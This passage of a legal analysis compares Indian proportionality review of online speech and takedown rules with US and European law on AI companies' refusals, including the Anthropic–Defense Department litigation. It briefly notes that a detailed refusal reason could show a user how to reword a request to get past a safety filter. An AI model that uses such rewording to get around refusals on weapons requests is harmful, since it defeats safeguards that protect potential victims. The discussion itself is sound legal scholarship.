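These American rulings concern political speech, which both methods protect more strongly than almost any other kind. Trial judges issued the rulings, and no appeals court has yet decided whether an election deepfake law violates the First Amendment. The states' laws were broad, so their defeats don't show that a narrow law would fail.

The main reason for the defeats in California and Hawaii applies poorly to the example statute's refusal duty. A correction can undo some of the damage from an election deepfake because the harm comes from people believing something false, but a working recipe for a nerve agent contains no falsehood to correct. Education about weapons wouldn't protect the public from someone who already wants to use them. A government defending the refusal duty would still have to respond to other proposals, such as verified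 access for researchers.

The cases are even less relevant to the licence and the release limit, because nobody disputed that a campaign video is expression, whereas the first American argument about model weights would be over whether they are expression. Park's criticism of Hawaii's record is more widely useful. If legislators write down which alternatives they considered and why those would not work, judges can review that reasoning under either method.

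## Indian review of online speech rules

India is a hard test for proportionality review because its courts apply the method to a government that often demands the removal of online speech. According to X's own figures, reported in Mishra's *Courts examine Centre's digital takedown powers in Sahyog, FCU cases*, Indian authorities asked the company to remove posts 29,118 times from January to June 2025, and it complied 26,641 times.

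### The closed list and the four-part test

Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution gives every citizen freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" by law, but only on eight grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence.

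Judges can't add to the list of purposes for which speech may be restricted, but Parliament can. In *Sakal Papers v. Union of India* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down limits on how many pages a newspaper could print at a given price, because helping smaller newspapers wasn't a listed purpose. In 1950 the Court ruled for two magazines, one that Madras had banned and one that Delhi had tried to censor before publication, and within about a year Parliament had added public order to the list. Falsehood and public safety are not on it, so a government would have to defend an AI safety law as protecting public order or the security of the state.

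India's Supreme Court adopted a four-part proportionality test in *Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016), in which private colleges unsuccessfully challenged state control of their admissions and fees. Justice A.K. Sikri drew the steps (proper purpose, suitability, necessity and balancing) from the work of the Israeli judge Aharon Barak. The case concerned the freedom to run a business, but the Constitution uses the same phrase, "reasonable restrictions", for limits on that freedom and on speech.

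*Puttaswamy v. Union of India* extended the four-part test to privacy. Nine judges recognised a right to privacy in 2017, and a year later five judges reviewed Aadhaar, a biometric identity scheme covering more than a billion people. The majority upheld most of it. At the necessity step, Justice Sikri noted that the challengers could not suggest a less intrusive system that would work. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud applied the same test but dissented because he thought the state had to prove that less intrusive systems would fail.

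### *Shreya Singhal* and the online speech offence

In 2012 police near Mumbai arrested a young woman who had complained on Facebook that the city had shut down after a politician's death. They also arrested a friend who had liked the post. The police relied on section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send "grossly offensive" messages online, or false ones meant to cause annoyance or inconvenience. Shreya Singhal, a law student, challenged the section.

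The Supreme Court struck down section 66A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Justice Rohinton Nariman wrote that words such as "annoyance" were too vague for users or police to tell what was illegal. He also distinguished discussing or advocating an idea from inciting people to act on it, and held that the section punished discussion, advocacy and incitement without any close connection to public order.

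*Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* is the strongest Indian ruling for online speech, but it is weak evidence for the four-part test. The Supreme Court decided it a year before *Modern Dental College*, and Justice Nariman borrowed much of his reasoning on vagueness and overbreadth from American cases. Police kept opening cases under section 66A after the Court struck it down, and in October 2022 the Court ordered them to stop.

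### *Anuradha Bhasin* and internet shutdowns

In August 2019 the authorities cut off phone and internet services in Jammu and Kashmir as the central government revoked the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, told the Supreme Court that her newspaper could not publish normally.

In January 2020 the Court held in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that Article 19 protects speech over the internet, that officials must publish shutdown orders, and that a shutdown must be proportionate and can't last indefinitely. The Court did not restore the service but told the officials who had ordered the shutdown to review their orders. When another group asked for faster mobile internet that May, the Court referred the question to a committee led by the home ministry's most senior civil servant. High-speed mobile service returned in February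 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

A more recent emergency ended similarly. In June 2026 the government blocked the messaging service Telegram across India to stop fraud before a medical entrance exam. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court dismissed Telegram's challenge two days before the exam, finding the block proportionate in an emergency. Removing the channels that sold fake papers would have been less restrictive, but fraudsters can quickly open new ones, and a court that demanded evidence of necessity would have asked how quickly they were doing so.

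### *Kunal Kamra* and the fact-checking unit

In 2023 the central government gave itself the power to set up a unit that would identify "fake, false or misleading" online information about government business. If a platform left up a post the unit had identified, it risked losing its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what users post. Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian known for political satire, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court along with the Editors Guild of India and other media groups.

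Two judges disagreed in January 2024, so a third, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, broke the tie that September. Business Standard's *SC to hear Centre's plea against HC order striking down IT rules* reports that he found the rule so vague and broad that it could deter platforms as well as individuals from lawful speech. He also held that the rule failed the proportionality test and that the state may not restrict speech merely because officials call it false, since falsehood isn't among the grounds for restriction in Article 19(2).

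The government appealed 400 days late. In March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the delay and agreed to hear the case, but did not suspend Chandurkar's ruling. The government told the judges it wanted to regulate misinformation without blocking content completely. Chief Justice Surya Kant expressed concern about fake messages about the army, so the challengers can't assume they will win again.

### The Sahyog takedown portal

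The Information Technology Act gives the government two ways to get a post removed. Section 69A lets it order a block for reasons such as security or public order. The rules normally provide for a hearing before a committee, and in an emergency the committee must receive the case within 48 hours. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Shreya Singhal* because of its safeguards. Under section 79(3)(b), the government can notify a platform of unlawful material without a hearing, and the platform loses its safe harbour if it fails to remove the material promptly. Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal run by the home ministry.

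X argued that section 79(3)(b) only sets a condition for safe harbour, and that officials were using it to avoid the safeguards in section 69A. In September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case, *X Corp. v. Union of India*. Hindustan Times' *Karnataka HC seeks Centre’s reply on X Corp’s appeal against Sahyog portal* reports that he found the portal consistent with the Act and thought social media needed regulation. He also held that X, an American company, couldn't rely on Article 19, because only citizens have the rights it protects.

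The last point lets a judge avoid proportionality review, much as an American judge can avoid First Amendment review by finding that a chatbot's words aren't speech. But Indian users are citizens, and the Supreme Court has long recognised their right to receive information. Nagaprasanna's reasoning therefore blocks the company's claim more easily than a claim by a user whose post or news feed is affected.

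About a month after the ruling, the government limited who may send these notices. Police notices must now come from an officer ranked deputy inspector general or higher, and a more senior official must review all notices every month. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court enforced these limits for a news company whose Facebook page had been blocked since August. The notice came from a police superintendent, who was too junior to send it, and nothing showed that anyone had reviewed it. Hindustan Times reports that the court ordered Meta to restore the page and said the news company must receive a copy of any future notice. Because the notice broke procedural rules, the judge did not need to weigh speech against security.

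The portal's validity is still undecided. X appealed, but in July 2026 the Supreme Court halted four cases about Sahyog in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts while it considered whether to hear them itself, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The order did not stop officials from using the portal. In October another Supreme Court bench, hearing a case about child sexual abuse material, called Sahyog "a step in the right direction". The judges wanted at least three trained people to verify each item before it entered a national blocking database, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material*. Officials do not have to meet that standard for the ordinary notices X is challenging.

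### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

India changed its information technology rules again on 10 February 2026, with effect ten days later. The changes cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic images, audio or video made or altered by computer. Platforms must label it, and large platforms must ask users to declare it. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* (2026) notes that routine edits such as colour correction are exempt if they don't misrepresent the original. The government dropped a proposal that the label fill a tenth of the image.

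The labelling duty should be fairly easy to defend. In *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), the Supreme Court let the state make cinemas show educational films, reasoning that compulsory speech can help people make informed decisions. The duty's lack of an exception for satire is a weakness, particularly as the EU's AI Act has one.

The new deadlines are harder to justify. Platforms now have three hours to obey a court order or government notice, down from 36, and two hours to act on complaints about sexual deepfakes, down from 24. Hindustan Times' *A sledgehammer approach to monitoring AI-origin info* (2026) objects that the three-hour limit applies to every kind of unlawful content, though the government presented the changes as a response to deepfakes. It also objects that the draft released for public comment did not contain the shorter deadlines. Maheshwari and Majumdar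 (2026), in *Deepfake media is a problem*, welcome action on deepfakes but argue that such short deadlines encourage platforms to delete posts before reviewing them. The government's best reply is that a post can do most of its damage within hours, but this supports a short deadline more for a faked riot video than for an old newspaper article.

Another rule, 4(4), requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove content "exactly identical" to material they have already taken down after an official notice. Meta restricted just over 41,000 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025 and more than 5.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026). That is about 130 times as many. The rule took effect during the later period and is a likely cause of the increase,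 but the totals don't separate lawful posts from unlawful ones, and many of the items may be copies.

Two challenges to rule 4(4) have reached the Delhi High Court. LiveLaw, a legal news site, sued after Meta restricted three of its Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, two of them within 15 minutes of posting. The next hearing is on 18 January 2027. Manu Jain, an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, claims that Meta's system blocks posts showing or naming the party's leader Rahul Gandhi. Asianet Newsable's *Manu Jain Challenges Automated Blocking Of Rahul Gandhi Social Posts* (2026) lists birthday wishes and a wedding invitation among the blocked posts.

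If Jain is right, Meta is removing far more than identical copies, and the government can say that the company has misapplied the rule. But a platform risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves an unlawful post up, and Mondaq's *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) explains that a platform keeps this protection when it removes a post to comply with the rules. This gives companies the same incentive to overblock as California's platform law did. The Delhi judges could reduce the problem by requiring notice to the user and a quick human review.

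### How a refusal duty and a licence would fare

India already has a limited refusal duty. The 2026 rules require intermediaries offering synthetic media tools to use technical measures against unlawful creations, including material on preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition. The rules cover images, audio and video, so they do not apply to a chatbot's written instructions.

The example statute's refusal duty would cover written answers too. A challenger could cite *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), in which the Supreme Court protected a film about caste-based job quotas from threats of violence. The Court said the danger from speech must be close and direct, like "a spark in a powder keg", to justify restricting it. The government could answer that instructions for mass-casualty weapons threaten the security of the state even if nobody uses them immediately. An Indian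 court would probably accept this argument if the law defined the forbidden instructions precisely. Sikri's approach to necessity would require the challenger to suggest a workable alternative, such as verified access for researchers, while Chandrachud's would require the government to explain why it had rejected one.

In March 2024, the government issued an advisory telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. This resembled a licensing requirement, and the government dropped it two weeks later. An advisory would have been a poor basis for a licence, because Article 19(2) requires restrictions on speech to have the authority of law.

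A statute would have a better chance. In *K.A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld censorship of films before release, as long as the censors followed clear standards. But in *Madhyamam Broadcasting v. Union of India* (2023), it ruled for MediaOne, a television channel, after the government refused on security grounds to renew its permission to broadcast. The government had given its reasons to the judges in a sealed envelope and withheld them from the channel. Chandrachud, by then chief justice, applied the proportionality test and held that the government could not invoke national security without supporting facts. The example statute's licence would probably fail here too, but a narrower one might survive if the developer could see the regulator's reasons.

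### The test or the judges

Challengers in these online speech cases have done best by showing that a rule was vague, served a purpose outside Article 19(2), or gave power to the wrong official. They have done worst when the result depended on whether a milder measure would work in an emergency. Aparna Chandra, an Indian constitutional scholar, argues in *Proportionality in India: A Bridge to Nowhere?* (2020) that the Supreme Court has adopted the four-part proportionality test without requiring enough evidence from the state. This criticism is narrower than the claim that balancing always favours governments, and judges could address it by putting the burden of proof on the state.

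Indian judges have sometimes struck down measures because officials had not justified them. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the central bank's order that banks stop serving cryptocurrency businesses, because the central bank had not shown that any bank had been harmed. In 2024 five of the court's judges struck down a scheme for anonymous political donations, partly because the government had not shown that it was the least restrictive way to protect donors' privacy. The ruling came weeks before a general election, and the governing party had received the largest share of the money.

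The rival explanation is that results depend on how willing judges are to confront the executive. Gautam Bhatia, a constitutional lawyer, has called the Supreme Court of the late 2010s an "executive court". The economists Madhav Aney and Giovanni Ko and the law professor Shubhankar Dam provide statistical evidence in *Jobs for Justice(s)* (2021), a study of Supreme Court cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014. In politically important cases, judges were more likely to write rulings for the government if they would retire early enough for that government to reward them with a post.

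All those cases predate *Modern Dental College*, so the four-part test can't have caused the pattern. The Court's most notorious act of deference came even earlier, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), when it held that political prisoners could not challenge their detention in court during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency. The Court formally overruled that decision in *Puttaswamy*.

The rival explanation fits the Kashmir case well, since the judges announced demanding principles and then left the executive to apply them, but it fits the ruling on political donations badly. The test probably has some effect of its own when judges make the government prove necessity, but India has too few comparable cases to separate that effect from the judges' willingness to rule against the government.

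## Refusals by private AI companies

An AI company can decline lawful requests or close an account even if no law requires it to. In the United States, the user has almost no free speech claim against the company, because the First Amendment binds only governments. European courts and legislators have made some companies take account of their users' freedom of expression, but it is unclear how far these requirements apply to chatbots.

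### The state action rule

The US Supreme Court applied this limit, known as the state action rule, strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York requires cable companies to reserve channels for the public, and New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the ones in Manhattan. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film criticising the nonprofit, which broadcast it but later suspended them. They sued and lost, five to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body counts as the state only in a few situations, such as when it does something only governments have traditionally done, when the government compels its action, or when the two act jointly. Hosting other people's speech doesn't fall under the first of these, since private companies have always done it.

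An AI company's link to government is usually weaker than that nonprofit's. Bassini notes that US courts have also refused to treat social media platforms as state actors.

Users can still rely on ordinary law. A company that closes a paid account may owe a refund, and civil rights laws forbid many businesses from turning customers away because of race or religion. These laws seldom help someone when a model declines to answer a question, because companies rarely promise to answer everything.

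### Refusals as the company's own speech

A legislature could try to help users by ordering AI companies to answer them. Texas imposed a similar rule on social media in 2021, forbidding large platforms to remove posts for the viewpoint they expressed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan compared Facebook's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page. She relied on a 1974 decision that struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. A platform that leaves out some posts and promotes others is making its own expressive product, she reasoned, and a state can't interfere just because it wants a better balance of views. The Court made no final ruling on the law, but it made clear that the Texas rule was unlikely to survive if applied to such feeds.

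An AI developer could claim the same protection for its model's refusals, as Barthold argues. It could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create websites for same-sex weddings. Writing an essay for a user is closer to designing a website than to hosting a post.

The government would answer with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which let Congress require universities that took federal money to admit military recruiters, because hosting recruiters didn't make the universities say anything. It could also quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where she asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means. Her doubt has less force when a developer has trained its model to decline a specific request.

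If courts accept the developer's argument, a developer could use it against a law requiring its model to set out the case against vaccines, and also against the example statute's duty to refuse weapon requests. The refusal duty has a much stronger justification, but in both cases the developer would be claiming the same right to decide what its model says. That right would not protect users, who would have no constitutional claim if a company trained its model never to criticise the company's owner.

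### Officials who pressure companies

A private company's refusal can raise a First Amendment problem if a government official demanded it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it after a school shooting. According to the complaint, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats against third parties to punish or suppress its views.

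*Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on social media platforms, shows how hard it is for users to prove that the government caused a private company to restrict their speech. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the states and users who sued had no standing. Platforms had begun restricting posts about COVID-19 and elections before many of their contacts with officials, and often used their own judgement, so the challengers could not trace particular removals to particular officials. They also couldn't show that officials were likely to cause such restrictions on their posts again.

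A chatbot user would probably find it even harder to prove that an official influenced a refusal. Developers use many examples and written policies to train models to refuse, and a user who sees only the refusal can't tell whether an official played a part. The developer would usually know about a threat from an official and could sue under *Vullo*, but it might prefer to stay on good terms with the government. A lawsuit by either the user or the developer would normally be against the official, so it wouldn't give users a general right to an answer from the company.

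### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 the US government tried to make an AI company remove limits on the use of its models rather than add them. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) demanded in late 2025 that Anthropic let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

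On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain if it didn't agree. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

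In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that Anthropic's private and public statements about its limits were protected. The department wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same limits had applied for two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance.

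Lin also considered *Pickering*, an American balancing test for speech by public employees and contractors. She thought it didn't apply because the government had done far more than end a contract, but found that the government would lose under it too. The ban reached agencies with no role in national security, and the order to contractors covered dealings unrelated to the military. A European court could have made the same points at the necessity step.

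The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its advocacy. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

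Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

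In disagreeing about free speech, the judges drew different conclusions about the government's motive and emphasised different facts about refusals. The wording of the laws doesn't explain their disagreement. Katsas relied on the fact that Claude had declined tasks for government users. Lin noted that the main example involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military and couldn't see how the military used the model.

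In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who filed a brief for the department argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

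On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

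Lin's ruling protects a company that argues for its limits, but she didn't have to decide whether the limits themselves, or a model's refusals, are speech. An order under the Defense Production Act to supply Claude without restrictions would have raised that question more directly.

### Horizontal effect in Germany and Strasbourg

Outside the United States, constitutional rights can also affect disputes between private parties. Lawyers call this horizontal effect, and the classic case is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Lüth* decision of 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor obtained an injunction under a private law rule against deliberately causing harm in an immoral way. The Constitutional Court reversed the injunction, holding that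 basic rights express values that apply throughout the legal system, so courts must interpret even private law in light of them. A court therefore had to consider Lüth's freedom of expression when deciding whether his call for a boycott was immoral.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this idea to Facebook in July 2021. Facebook had deleted two users' posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily blocked their accounts. The court said that Facebook was not bound by basic rights as a state is, and could ban legal posts. But it had to balance its freedoms against its users', so it needed an objective reason for a removal and a fair procedure. Facebook had to tell users about a removal, at least afterwards, and normally warn them before blocking an account. In both cases it had to give reasons, let the user reply and then reconsider. Its terms didn't guarantee this, so the court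 held the relevant terms invalid and ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

In private disputes, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state has done enough to protect people's rights. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the private owner of a shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there against a plan to build on a playing field. The court found no violation, because the campaigners could still use the old town centre, go door to door or contact the press. But it said a state might have to step in if a property owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of free expression, as could happen in a town owned entirely by one company.

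The court went further in *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), where a landlord had evicted an Iraqi family for refusing to take down a satellite dish. It found a violation because the Swedish courts had enforced the lease without giving enough weight to the family's interest in receiving programmes from their home region.

A chatbot user who can switch to a competitor resembles the campaigners in *Appleby*. The user's claim would be stronger if a few companies with the same policy controlled most access to information. Even then, the claim would be against the state for failing to act, and the court would probably leave the state a good deal of choice about the remedy.

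### Whether platform rules apply to chatbots

EU legislators have turned part of this case law into a direct duty. Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Article 17 requires hosting services to explain why they have removed a user's content or closed an account. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, whose account X had quietly made harder to find, partly because X had not explained the restriction properly. Bassini thinks Article 14(4) has put respect for free expression into practice between companies and users, whereas national courts had applied horizontal effect inconsistently.

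However, he doubts that AI providers fit the Act's categories. A host stores what other people supply, while a model produces text that no third party wrote, which suggests an editorial role. Article 14 also concerns restrictions on information that users provide, which includes their prompts but not the answers they want.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' conversations and files could count as a host, so it might have to explain closing an account even if it doesn't have to explain declining a question. The Act may also cover search features. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, above the threshold of 45 million for a very large search engine. The European Commission began assessing whether to designate the service as one. Designation would require OpenAI to assess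 risks to free expression, but it wouldn't by itself settle whether a refusal restricts information that the user provided. No EU court appears to have ruled on that question.

German contract law could provide some of the protection that the Digital Services Act doesn't, since the 2021 Facebook rulings didn't depend on the Act. But in those cases Facebook had deleted what users had said to other people. A user whose request a chatbot refuses can still speak and loses only one source of help, so a court would probably require less of the company.

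| Situation | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A model declines a lawful request | No free speech claim against the company | Uncertain, but a court might review the company's terms for fairness |
| A company closes an account without explanation | Contract and consumer law only | Probably a right to reasons if the company counts as a host |
| A law orders the developer to answer | The developer can claim that the law compels its speech | A court weighs the developer's freedoms against users' rights |
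| An official threatens the developer to make its model refuse | The developer can sue, but a user must trace the refusal to the official | The state would need a legal basis for the restriction and would have to show that it was proportionate |

### Lawsuits over safety refusals

A developer could object that horizontal effect would let people sue over refusals that prevent serious harm. A user who was refused help with a toxin could demand the reason, and a detailed answer might show how to reword the request. Even weak claims cost money to defend against, and a company might loosen its filters to avoid them. The legal pressure would also come from only one side, because refused users can sue at once, while the people a refusal protects don't know it protected them and won't be in court.

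Supporters of horizontal effect can reply that a court balancing the two sides' interests would take safety into account. The German court let Facebook ban lawful speech for an objective reason, and preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason than keeping discussion polite. The court also accepted that a company could block an account before hearing from the user in narrowly defined exceptional cases specified in its terms. A developer could list attempts to obtain weapon instructions among those cases. Article 14(4) refers to the interests of "all parties involved", which leaves room to consider potential victims. The developer could give the user a short reason, such as the name of the policy, and show the details of its filter only to a judge.

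This reply is convincing for refusals about weapons, but it doesn't remove the cost of lawsuits. A chatbot may decline thousands of requests an hour, and no company could hold a hearing for each. Courts could reserve full procedural rights for account closures and let users or consumer groups challenge a refusal policy as a whole. A company could then justify a narrow policy of refusing requests about nerve agents on safety grounds, but it would need a different reason for refusing to discuss one side of an election.
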